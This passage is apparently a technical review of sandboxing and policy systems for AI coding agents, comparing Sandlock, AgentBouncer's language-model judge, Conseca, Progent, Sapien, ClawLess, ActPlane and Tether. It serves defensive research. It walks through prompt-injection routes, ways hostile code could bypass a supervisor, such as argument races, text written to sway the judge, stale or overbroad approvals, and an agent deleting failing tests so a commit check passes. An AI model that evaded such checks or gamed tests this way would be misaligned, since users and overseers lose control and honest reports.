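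Systrace's protection was weaker than Provos had described. In the versions Watson examined, it copied arguments to a reserved area of the process's own memory, where any of its threads could change them. NetBSD removed Systrace at the end of 2007. OpenBSD kept it until 2016, then replaced it with `pledge`, which has a program declare in advance the kinds of calls it will make. OpenBSD's choice supports fixed rules, at least for programs whose authors know what the programs need.

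The Janus module handled the argument race more soundly by copying each sensitive argument into a kernel buffer and making the kernel use that copy, so later changes by the program had no effect. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Linux's user notification does not do the same, so a supervisor built on it has to prevent the race some other way.

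### Acting on the program's behalf

One remedy is for the supervisor to perform any call whose pointer arguments matter itself, instead of replying "continue". It copies the argument, checks the copy, performs the operation with the copy and returns the result, so later changes to the program's memory don't affect the operation.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock checks each network connection when a program attempts it. When a confined program calls `connect`, the supervisor duplicates the program's socket into its own process and reads the destination address once. If the address is on the list of allowed destinations, the supervisor connects the socket using its own copy of the address. It also checks before and after each read that the request is still live. In their test with short messages, the supervisor also had to handle every message, and a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20.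 An agent waiting on a package registry or a model provider would not notice the extra 35 microseconds.

Acting for another program is harder with files, because the supervisor has to resolve a path exactly as the program would. A relative path depends on the program's working directory, and `/proc/self` refers to whichever process opens it. Garfinkel's experience suggests that such details are easy to miss. Janus once kept its own record of which protocol each socket used, which could go out of date because its developers had overlooked one call that changes what a socket's number refers to. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel advises getting state from the kernel instead of keeping a copy.

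A supervisor cannot make some calls on another process's behalf. For example, `execve` replaces the program of the process that calls it, so a supervisor that called it would replace its own program.

### Freezing everything that could interfere

When a process calls `execve`, Sandlock's supervisor uses `/proc` and its own list of processes to find every thread and process that could write to the caller's memory. It halts them with `ptrace`, Linux's debugging interface, before reading the command line, and keeps them halted while it decides and lets the call continue. Sandlock also traces the creation of new processes so that a child cannot start running before the supervisor has registered it.

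On systems that restrict `ptrace`, Sandlock refuses the call. This is the right choice for security, but it means a program may fail to start on one machine and work on another. Tracing also slows process creation. In a test that created 1,000 processes, each took about 530 microseconds, most of it spent on tracing.

Freezing guarantees that the supervisor and the kernel read the same command line, but the command line may not reveal what the program does. Wang and Zheng point out that hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it, so they treat the command line as a signal, for example that the installation has finished and the tests are starting. The supervisor can then withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

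### Letting the kernel decide after it has read the arguments

Sandlock leaves rules about file paths to Landlock, which checks access after the kernel has worked out which file a path refers to, so an attacker can't get around the check by changing the path afterwards. Sandlock's supervisor can tighten the path rules during the run, but its callback for custom policies never receives a path and so can't approve one. This is sensible for anything the policy's author can list in advance, but it doesn't help with `~/.bashrc`, where the right decision depends on the task.

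Watson's preferred solution was to put the whole security check inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the object. The check can then hold a lock on the object so that nothing changes between the decision and the operation. Linux security modules such as Landlock, AppArmor and SELinux run their checks at points like this, called hooks. Developers can also attach their own checks through eBPF, a facility for loading small verified programs into the kernel. An eBPF program can look up information that another program has stored for it, such as which task is under way, so its decisions can depend on context without a supervisor having to answer each call. But loading an eBPF program generally requires administrator rights, which is why Sandlock doesn't use eBPF.

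A check inside the kernel has to be quick, but a language model or a person is slow. In *Landlock supervise*, Tingmao Wang (2025) proposed that Landlock pause a forbidden access and ask a supervisor, which might prompt the user. One patch in the series, Wang's *Creating supervisor events for filesystem operations* (2025), came with a note that it was "problematic" because the kernel held an exclusive lock on the parent directory while waiting for the answer. A user who was slow to answer could hold up other programs that needed the same directory.

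A talk at Linux Security Summit Europe (2026) describes a series of Landlock extensions, the first of which is in Linux 7.2. With the full series, a sandboxing tool could learn of a refused access, change the rules and then let the request go ahead. For use today, the speaker wrote libturnstile, a library that relies on user notification and on bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second location. If the remaining extensions reach the kernel, a supervisor could base its decision on the file the kernel has found, which would remove much of the old objection to letting one decide on file access.

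### How AgentBouncer decides

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer, from November 2026, uses a language model as the judge. A seccomp filter passes the relevant calls to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container where the agent's tools run. The harness also provides information that a supervisor receiving only system calls would lack: when each tool call starts and ends, the command, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call.

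AgentBouncer first reduces each call to three parts: an operation, the resource it acts on, and an access mode. Opening `/dev/null` for writing becomes the operation `open`, the resource `/dev/null` and the mode "write". The mode applies only to files and is either read or write. AgentBouncer then looks for an answer in four places, and the first match settles the matter:

1. earlier verdicts by the judge on exactly the same request in the same run
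2. a preset profile, written before the run
3. wider permissions that the judge has granted during the run
4. the judge itself

The default profile has 60 records, all of which grant permissions. They allow programs in `/bin` to run, any program to read the shared libraries in `/lib`, and a tool to stop processes that it started. Joos and Pradel left out records that deny access to known attack targets so that the results would not depend on rules tailored to their own test. Users can add such records, which override permissions within the profile.

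AgentBouncer's fixed profile settles almost 97% of requests, leaving an average of 7.8 per task for the judge. Those few requests matter most because the profile by itself blocks nearly all useful work.

Much of the saving comes from permissions that cover more than one action. When a test run creates a temporary file, the judge may allow the write and extend the permission to the whole temporary folder, so it doesn't have to rule on the next hundred files. Its instructions allow this only if everything in the folder is equally safe. All verdicts expire at the end of the run, because a permission that suits installing a system tool may be wrong for editing documentation.

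### Necessity and safety

The judge considers whether the task and the current command need the request, and whether the request is safe. It rejects unsafe requests however necessary they seem, and allows safe requests that are clearly necessary. When the need is less obvious, the judge must be more certain that the request is safe. For example, it allows an agent to write a scratch script to `/tmp` even if the script's purpose isn't clear yet, because agents often try things out and the file can do little harm.

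Appending to `~/.bashrc` shows how the two questions interact. The write is plainly necessary if the user wants a directory on the search path, but if the user wants a README updated, it is unnecessary and the possible harm counts against it.

Refusing a single call disrupts an agent's work much less than killing a process or rejecting a whole command. When the malicious patch checker tried to delete the group-password file, AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, so the tool finished its legitimate check and the agent completed its task. After each command, AgentBouncer gives the agent a summary of what the judge refused, which may help the agent notice a misbehaving tool.

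Network traffic needs separate treatment because `connect` reveals only an address and a port. AgentBouncer allows connections to the same machine and to its own proxy, and refuses all others. A test suite that starts a local server therefore works, though it would fail under the simple socket filter. The proxy decrypts web traffic and gives the judge each request's method, full URL and content. For other traffic, the judge gets only the destination and port. In one test attack, a script tried to read a configuration file and send it to an outside server. The judge allowed the read in three of the four versions, since reading that file does no harm, and refused to let the data out in all four.

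### Whether AgentBouncer is open to the argument race

Joos and Pradel do not mention the argument race. They write that allowed calls "proceed as usual", which sounds like the "continue" reply. But AgentBouncer needs Linux 5.14, which introduced a way for a supervisor to hand over an opened file and answer the call in one step. It may therefore open files on the program's behalf, which would be safe. It cannot start programs that way, and Joos and Pradel describe nothing like Sandlock's freezing. They have promised to release the code, which should show whether AgentBouncer is vulnerable to the race.

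The omission matters because their threat model includes malicious tools and poisoned repositories, whose code could exploit a race. A race could also defeat the rule that forces traffic through the proxy, because that rule depends on an address the program passes by pointer. Their description of the test attacks doesn't suggest that any of them tried to change arguments during a check. The measured attack success rate of 10.59% therefore shows how good the judge's decisions are, but not how hard it would be to bypass the judge.

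The existing remedies would work with any kind of supervisor, so these problems are not a reason to reject a language model as judge. AgentBouncer would be slower but much harder to deceive if it opened files and connections itself and froze other threads before each `execve`.

### Where the judge goes wrong

With AgentBouncer in place, 36 of the 340 test attacks succeeded. The agent ran the harmful code in 98.53% of the tests, so the protection came almost entirely from the refusal of individual calls. The results differ by the route of the attack:

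| Route of the attack | Successes out of 85 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the task | 11 | 12.94% |
| Planted script that the task tells the agent to run | 13 | 15.29% |
| Malicious tool | 6 | 7.06% |
| Harmful code in the repository's tests or imports | 6 | 7.06% |

The first two routes put the attacker's words into the task description, which the judge reads. Attacks through these routes succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two. The difference is only twelve attacks, but one would expect it to be in this direction, because a judge that bases its decisions on what the task needs is more likely to allow a script's actions if the task description calls the script a required check.

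Joos and Pradel reply that most of the extra successes were not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. A cover story did not help when the harm was visible in the call itself. For instance, the judge blocked a supposedly mandatory check that would have overwritten the user's cloud credentials. In 11 of the 17 attack categories, no attack succeeded by any route. AgentBouncer also withholds tool outputs from the judge, which closes one channel for injected text, but an attacker can still influence the judge through the agent's stated reasons.

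This is a fair answer for the attacks they tested. But the added instructions were written to persuade the agent, and the judge saw them only because it reads the same task. An attacker who knew about the judge could write text aimed at it, the weakness Ji and colleagues warn about. The 14.12% is probably better read as the rate for attackers who do not know about the judge. Joos and Pradel describe distinguishing a user's intent from injected instructions as an open problem.

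Reused decisions caused 2 of the 36 successes. In one, a harmless search read a file about the processor under `/sys`, where Linux publishes information about the machine, and the judge extended the permission to all of `/sys`, far more than the search required. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a new ruling. The harm was trivial because the setting contained only the size of a reserved area of memory, and Joos and Pradel note that the judge allowed the same read when asked directly in other versions of the attack.

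A decision can also become outdated. If the judge allows a script to run and an attacker then changes it, the approval still applies. Joos and Pradel answer that the altered script would need to make new requests to do damage, and that AgentBouncer would check those too. This holds as long as the requests fall outside both the preset profile and the permissions already granted in the run.

The most instructive failure involves `~/.bashrc`, the same file that illustrates why context matters. Of 20 attempts to write malicious code into it, 5 succeeded. The judge could see that a program was trying to write to the file but not what it was writing, so a new search path and a hidden attack could look the same. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge the content. That seems right, but it takes more than a longer prompt, because a program opens a file before writing to it and the supervisor has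 no content to show at the moment of `openat`. The supervisor would also have to pause the later `write` calls, or hold back the changes until the judge had read them. An attacker could also include text in the file meant to influence the judge.

Reading the content would still miss harm that comes later. Code that an agent adds to a project may do nothing until an automated build runs it the next day, on another machine, after AgentBouncer has shut down. Joos and Pradel acknowledge this limit.

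The judge also wrongly refuses harmless actions. In runs without an attack, it did so in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. Commands such as `ls` open `/etc/passwd` to look up user names and show numeric IDs if they can't. Requests for this file made up 79% of the wrong refusals in the runs with attacks. The judge's instructions list the file as sensitive, so this error came from a written guideline more than from poor judgement, and an extra record in the profile would probably fix it.

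How often the judge errs also depends on which model it uses. When Joos and Pradel replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 10.59% to 7.65%. They changed the agent's model at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the judge. AgentBouncer records a one-sentence justification with each of the judge's verdicts, so a reviewer can later see why a request passed.

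## The case for writing rules for each task

AgentBouncer consults a language model whenever no existing permission covers a request, which happens about eight times in an average repair task. Another approach consults the model once, before the agent starts. The model reads the user's request, plus any project files that an attacker could not have written, and produces rules for that task alone. These rules depend on context, but an ordinary program applies them to each action, so no model has to judge each step.

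### Why one set of rules does not fit every task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give the example of deleting an email, which may be what the user wants during a clean-up of old mail but a serious mistake at any other time. People who write rules in advance cannot foresee every situation, so their rules block too much in some situations and allow too much in others. This was tolerable while each program had a narrow purpose, but Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that as a system takes on more kinds of work, its rules must become more fine-grained.

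*Sapien*, whose authors include Tsai and Bagdasarian, makes the same point with a payment tool called `send_money`. An agent needs the tool if the user asks it to refund someone who paid them last week. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the same call is theft. A fixed rule must either permit the call in both cases, which allows the theft, or forbid it in both, which prevents the refund. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe the same dilemma in *Progent*. Rules that fit one task are too narrow for the next, but loosening them to cover every task makes them too broad to stop attacks.

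Coding agents have the same problem. A fixed profile that allows network access for a package install also allows it while the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the README.

### Writing rules from trusted text

Tsai and Bagdasarian built a prototype called Conseca for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux machine. A developer decides which information to trust. In the prototype, the trusted information was the user's name, the date, the users' email addresses and mail categories, and the names of files and directories. The contents of emails and files were untrusted, so the model that wrote the rules never received them.

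For each command the agent might use, the model writes three things: whether the task needs the command, a pattern its arguments must match, and a human-readable reason. Suppose the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules then allow `send_email` only from the user's own address, to an address at the user's company, with "urgent" in the subject. They forbid `delete_email` entirely because the request doesn't require deleting anything. A short program compares each proposed command with these patterns, so text in an email cannot override Conseca's rules, just as it cannot override a seccomp filter.

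Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with two fixed policies on 20 tasks, each of which they ran five times:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Stopped inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email that told the reader to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The comparison favors Conseca because every task required some change to files or mail, so the strict policy was bound to fail. A careful administrator would have written a policy between the two extremes.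 The experiment shows that a model can write usable rules, but it is weak evidence that they are better than good fixed ones.

Conseca has two limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. Its rules are only as good as the interpretation of what the user wants by the model that writes them, and that model can't plan for anything that depends on text it isn't allowed to read. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the model can't determine which actions to permit.

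### When the agent learns the task as it goes

Shi and colleagues address the second limit by letting the rules change during the run. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to messages addressed to that name.

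The danger is that the model now reads untrusted text. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose a rule that allows it. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

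which means that *P′* allows nothing that *P* did not already allow. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison, so no injected text can influence it. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

The solver cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. Posting on Slack and forwarding the inbox both require a new permission, and in both cases the request comes from the text of an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. The solver prevents this only if the person or program approving expansions refuses the bad ones. Users would see few prompts, however, because only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions.

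On AgentDojo, the collection of test attacks that Ji and colleagues also used, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second collection, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts blocked nothing and the results reflect how well the model wrote the rules. The first policy, written from the user's request alone, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate was 0%.

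### Why rules need a memory

Even precise conditions on each call can omit something important about the sequence of calls. For the refund, a simple list of permitted tools would contain `list_transactions` and `send_money`. It would stop the agent from sending email, but a hijacked agent could still send any amount to any account. The rule can't specify the correct recipient in advance because the agent finds it only by reading the transactions.

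*Sapien* solves this with rules that describe whole sequences of tool calls and store earlier results. A policy for the refund could look like this:

```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount_received))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@past` saves the list of transactions under a name. The two predicates are short Python functions that the model writes along with the policy. They check the proposed recipient and amount against the saved list. The agent must read the transactions first, and it can then pay only someone who appears in them. The check uses untrusted data, but the model writes the criteria before the agent reads anything, and they don't change afterward.

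Sapien has two further features for cases that cannot be settled in code beforehand. If a user delegates part of the task to a document, such as a to-do list on a web page, the policy contains a gap that the model fills once the agent has fetched the page. If a condition depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a file, Sapien can send a model a yes-or-no question about the two texts. Fooling the model at that point does not change the permitted recipient.

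The security test was unusually severe because the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, rather than testing whether it would obey planted injections. They then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while a per-task list of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The advantage was larger on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks for which the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools the task needs. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of those 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32.4%. With Sapien, the agent completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than it did without a policy.

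Sapien is slow to start, however. It spent an average of 148 seconds writing the policy for each Toolathlon task, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. That delay is acceptable for a long job but hard to justify for a short one such as correcting a README.

### What a check on tool calls cannot see

Conseca, Progent and Sapien all check tool calls, which show more about what an agent is doing than system calls do. A call to `send_money` contains the recipient and the amount in readable form, while the system calls beneath it would show only encrypted traffic to port 443.

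The disadvantage is that the check ends when the tool starts. If a coding agent requests `npm test`, a tool-level policy checks only that command. The test runner may then open the user's SSH key, and the policy cannot stop it. Conseca has the same limitation even though its tool calls are shell commands, because it matches the command's text, not the program's behaviour. The malicious patch checker from Joos and Pradel's tests would pass all three systems' checks whenever the task needed a patch checker. Sapien's design explicitly assumes that tools behave as documented.

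Some actions may not reach the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an unmodified agent and its tools, but in that mode it does not cover tools built into the agent, such as Claude Code's file editor.

Task-specific rules are hardest to write for general-purpose tools. *Sapien* acknowledges that its rules work best with narrow tools, because deciding whether an arbitrary Python script matches the user's intent would require analysing the program. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers disabled the tool for running Python and made Sapien restrict the terminal to particular commands. A coding agent can't work for long with such a tool disabled, because its main tool is a shell and much of its job is running newly written code.

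### Compiling a policy into system-call checks

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) place the checks on system calls instead. They assume that an agent will eventually turn hostile and be able to attack any safeguard. A ClawLess policy consists of logical statements about files, processes, sockets and devices, and about what downloaded scripts, the agent and the monitor may each do with them. An SMT solver checks the policy against general principles, for example that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent that runs it.

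A compiler then translates the policy into rules for individual system calls. One permission usually affects several calls. For example, a program can read a file with `read`, `mmap` or `sendfile`, so the compiler has to cover all three. At run time, a small BPF program runs at the start of every system call and passes control to a handler for that call's number. Developers can replace a handler while the agent is running. The agent also runs on gVisor, which handles most of the kernel's work for the sandbox so that fewer requests reach the real kernel.

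The policy can take account of earlier events. For a sensitive file *f* and an outgoing socket *s*, one rule is

*Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent))*

Here *P* is the agent's permissions, and □ means "at all later times". If the agent reads the sensitive file at time *t*, it can never again write to the outgoing socket. Until then it can use the network freely. Neither a seccomp filter nor a Landlock ruleset can enforce this rule by itself.

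The rule is so blunt that an agent that reads a configuration file containing a password could not install a package afterwards. If the harness ran under the same limits, the agent would also lose contact with a model on a provider's server. The design also has a gap. A BPF program at this point in a system call can inspect the call but cannot refuse it by itself, and Lu and colleagues do not describe the step that stops a forbidden call. They also report no measurements. ClawLess is best read as a demonstration that one can state such rules precisely and map them to Linux, but its practical value is still unknown. It adapts only to what the agent does and does not take the user's request into account.

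### A commit that needs a passing test

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines checks inside the kernel with rules specific to the project and task. Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, such as "run the tests before committing". The kernel cannot enforce this instruction because the instruction does not name the test command. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 64 projects and found that most such instructions have similar gaps. The agent can fill them because it already reads the project. In ActPlane, the agent or a separate model therefore writes the rule, and a compiler turns it into a table for an eBPF program in the kernel.

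For the JavaScript project, the rule could look like this, adapted from one that Zheng and colleagues wrote for a project in the language Go:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tested-commits:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
           since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test and fix any failures first."
```

The first line attaches the label `AGENT` to the Claude Code process. Every process it starts inherits the label, so the rule covers a commit inside a script as well as one that the agent requests directly. The `unless` condition holds once `npm test` has finished with exit code 0, the usual sign of success. It lapses when a process writes to a file under `src`. A typical run would go as follows:

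| Event | Is the condition met afterwards? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `src/app.js` | No | |
| The agent runs `git commit` | No | ActPlane kills the commit and gives the reason |
| `npm test` ends with exit code 1 | No | |
| The agent edits `src/app.js` again | No | |
| `npm test` ends with exit code 0 | Yes | |
| The agent edits `src/style.js` | No | |
| The agent runs `git commit` | No | ActPlane kills the commit and gives the reason |
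| `npm test` ends with exit code 0 | Yes | |
| The agent runs `git commit` | Yes | The commit succeeds |

The second refusal occurred because the tests had passed before the last edit but not since. A seccomp filter could not enforce this rule because it keeps no state between system calls, and a tool-level check would miss any edit or commit made inside a script.

Labels also follow data. A process that reads `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords, can acquire a label. If the process then writes to another file, that file acquires the label, and so does any process that later reads it. A rule can then block every process with the label from making network connections. The kernel stores up to 64 labels as the bits of one number, so passing them on takes a single operation.

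A rule has one of three effects. `block` refuses the operation at the kernel's security hooks before it happens, which avoids the race where a process changes a system call's arguments after they are checked. `kill` ends the process after the operation, which is risky if the operation does its damage at once. `notify` only sends the agent a message.

The commit rule has loopholes. Exit code 0 shows that a command called `npm test` reported success, which an agent could achieve by deleting the failing test or changing what the command does. A program that creates commits without running `git` would bypass the rule, though rules about its file writes and connections would still apply. These loopholes don't matter much for an agent that is careless but honest. Against hostile code, rules about files or network connections are far more dependable than rules about command names.

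### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues took 38 instructions from real projects and had a model produce five traces (recorded sequences of an agent's actions) for each, 190 in total. Two of the five obeyed the instruction and three broke it: one through a direct tool call, one through a script the agent had written earlier, and one through a harmless-looking file that performed the forbidden action. The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent continue for up to five steps. A language model then judged the outcome correct if the defence left permitted work alone or alerted the agent to a violation.

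| Defence | Violations handled, of 114 | Permitted work disturbed, of 76 | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The three tool-level defences did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden in another file, where ActPlane remained mostly effective. This difference is the best available evidence for enforcing task rules in the kernel. ActPlane's result was nearly the same, 77.4%, when the researchers repeated the replays with a different model as both agent and judge.

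Another test used 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and personal-assistant work. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote rules from the task description alone. ActPlane reduced the number of tasks that ended with unsafe behaviour from 106 to 28. The remaining cases involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service that the kernel hooks did not cover. The rules also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them, typically because a harmless operation was close to a forbidden one.

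The reduction in unsafe outcomes provides little evidence about prompt injection. In these tasks, the request itself leads to the unsafe act, so the rule writer could often read about the danger in the description. It wrote no rules for 58 tasks because their descriptions named no concrete operation.

ActPlane slowed the system only slightly. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier load. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%, and opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. That delay is small compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for each reply from its model. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

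### Explaining a refusal

An agent that receives only "Operation not permitted" may conclude that the machine is faulty and look for a way around the problem. ActPlane returns the reason from the rule's `because` line, which in the commit example also includes what the agent should do next.

To measure the effect of the explanations, Zheng and colleagues ran the same kernel checks without them. The checks detected violations at similar rates, 75.4% and 77.2%. When they detected a violation, the outcome counted as compliance in 97.7% of cases with an explanation and 31.4% without one.

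The true effect on behaviour is probably smaller than this gap suggests. The judging model was told to count a violation as handled if the agent received a message identifying it, even if the agent then stopped without complying. Explanations were therefore partly built into the test's definition of success, as well as being a cause of it. Sending them also accounts for some of the extra disturbance to permitted work, because a mistaken rule that only notifies the agent can do harm only if the agent receives the notice.

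Other tests suggest that explanations do help on some tasks. On 21 coding tasks, an agent under ActPlane with explanations scored 9.9 points higher for doing what the user asked than an agent with no enforcement. When Sapien refuses a call, it returns the condition that failed, along with its code. On the long Toolathlon tasks, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one. Most of those refusals blocked the one action that the task required, such as changing a payment, so there was no alternative to suggest.

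An explanation also tells a hijacked agent exactly which rule is blocking it. This should be harmless if the rule is sound, and a rule that works only while it is secret provides little protection anyway.

### A model that writes rules for a model

*Sapien* argues that a language model that cannot be trusted to act safely can still write the rules, because the two jobs differ. The rule writer reads the user's request and the tools' documentation but nothing that the agent finds later, so an attacker cannot send it instructions. It also performs one well-defined translation, whereas an agent makes dozens of decisions in a row and can drift further from its goal with each.

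This reply depends on the request being trustworthy, which it usually is when a user types it. But a coding agent's task is often an issue that a stranger wrote on a public website. Joos and Pradel's attacks worked best when they placed text in the task description, and a rule writer would read that text too. Project files raise the same problem, because whoever controls a downloaded repository also controls its standing instructions. Even the file names that Conseca trusts could carry a message if an attacker chose them. Text can therefore count as trusted only if the user trusts its author, which excludes much of what a coding agent normally reads.

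The second reply is that a compromised model can do limited damage if it can only tighten the rules. Progent's solver enforces this limit whenever the approver refuses expansions. ActPlane lets an agent add rules while it runs, and the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken a rule from a higher authority. According to Zheng and colleagues, rules that exist before the agent starts hold even if an attacker controls it. The rules an agent writes for itself help it follow instructions, but a hostile agent could leave them out.

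Neither reply addresses honest mistakes by the rule writer. Conseca and ActPlane attach a readable reason to each rule so that a person can check it. Few users are likely to do this for every task, since they approve commands so readily. People can still inspect a written rule after a failure and correct it, and the correction will hold.

### Rules that match too much or too little

A rule that is too broad lets attacks through if it permits actions, and stops legitimate work if it prohibits them. Both mistakes are common in generated rules.

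ActPlane disrupted permitted work 18 times, 17 of them because a prohibition matched too much. It missed violations largely because its rules matched too little. The model revised the rules once after seeing the evidence from the 28 unhandled violations, and 26 of the 28 then had a correct outcome. Such errors are therefore easy to repair with hindsight, but this result doesn't show that the revised rules would do better on new cases. Writing valid rules was easy. In a separate test, a model translated 607 instructions into rules that compiled, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt.

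Sapien's rules sometimes failed because the model guessed wrongly about data it had not seen. One rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database had "London Luxury". Others omitted a tool that the agent needed to look something up. Some rules were too loose, fixing the directory for a file write but not the file, so an attacker could change other files there. Loose rules accounted for 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on Toolathlon. Nearly all the rest depended on meaning, such as whether the text of a permitted email was honest, which no precise rule could have checked.

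Finer rules can let agents complete more work. On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks with Sapien than with a simple list of permitted tools. A model that must allow or forbid `send_email` for the whole task often forbids it as a precaution. If the model can restrict the recipient, it can allow the tool with less risk.

### How much has to change from task to task

A model may not need to write whole policies. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes preparing rules during development, with a version for each intention a user might have. This removes the delay at the start of a task and gives developers time to review the rules, but someone has to anticipate each intention.

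*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of rules for all tasks and changes only which files are sensitive or protected and which hosts the agent may contact. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, traces its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows them. If the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report inherited the inventory's label when the agent copied the data.

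On recorded runs from two software-work benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and raised a false alarm in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and raised a false alarm in 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave that model Tether's policy as text, false alarms fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. The model applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently, which is a good argument for enforcing the rules with a program, whoever writes them.

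Tether's perfect score doesn't cover background processes, databases or attacks that consist only of harmful content in a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the result partly reflects a good fit to the benchmark. The policy still needed 24 rules and many exceptions.

Even so, Tether casts doubt on whether each task needs a policy written from scratch. If experts write the general rules once and test them thoroughly, a model only has to fill in a short list of files and hosts for each task. The model can still get the list wrong, but a user could check it in a few seconds.

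## The case for combining fixed rules with a supervisor

Fixed rules can settle most of the requests that an agent's programs make, as AgentBouncer's preset profile did. It therefore makes sense for the kernel to enforce every rule that can be written in advance and for a supervisor to decide the rest. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock around this division, and several popular coding agents use looser versions of it.

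### Where each rule belongs

Sandlock makes each policy decision at the earliest point where it can be made soundly. If the policy's author knows the answer before the program starts, Sandlock turns it into a kernel rule. If the answer depends on something that appears only during the run, the supervisor decides. If neither a kernel rule nor the supervisor can decide without a race or a mismatch with what the kernel will do, Sandlock refuses the operation.

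Applied to the traced JavaScript task, the principle would sort rules like this:

| Rule | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs may write in the project but may not read the SSH keys | Landlock | The author can list the directories in advance, and Landlock acts after the kernel has found the file |
| Programs may connect only to TCP port 443, on any machine | Landlock | The port is the whole condition |
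| Programs may not use `io_uring` | seccomp-BPF | The call's number settles the question, and Landlock has no rule for it |
| Programs may connect only to the package registry | Supervisor | The address is behind a pointer that a filter cannot follow |
| Programs may download from the registry but not upload | Supervisor, with a proxy | The difference is in the content of the web request |
| Programs lose network access when the tests start | Supervisor | The answer depends on an earlier event |
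| A command may have at most 50 processes | Supervisor | A filter cannot keep count |
| Programs may connect to any subdomain of a site | Nobody, so Sandlock does not offer the rule | The supervisor checks addresses, and nobody can list them all in advance |

A small change to a rule can change which component enforces it. Landlock can enforce a rule that allows port 443 with no added overhead, but if the rule allows port 443 only at the registry, each connection has to go through the supervisor. Sandlock looks up the registry's address once, at the start of the run, and accepts only that address. Changing the registry's DNS records during the run therefore doesn't help an attacker, but a long task may fail if the registry moves to another address.

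Sandlock also will not start on a kernel that cannot enforce its rules. It needs Landlock version 6, which requires Linux 6.12 or later. For an agent, this seems better than Salaün's advice to enforce whatever the kernel supports, because few users would notice that part of the protection was missing.

### Withdrawing the network before the tests

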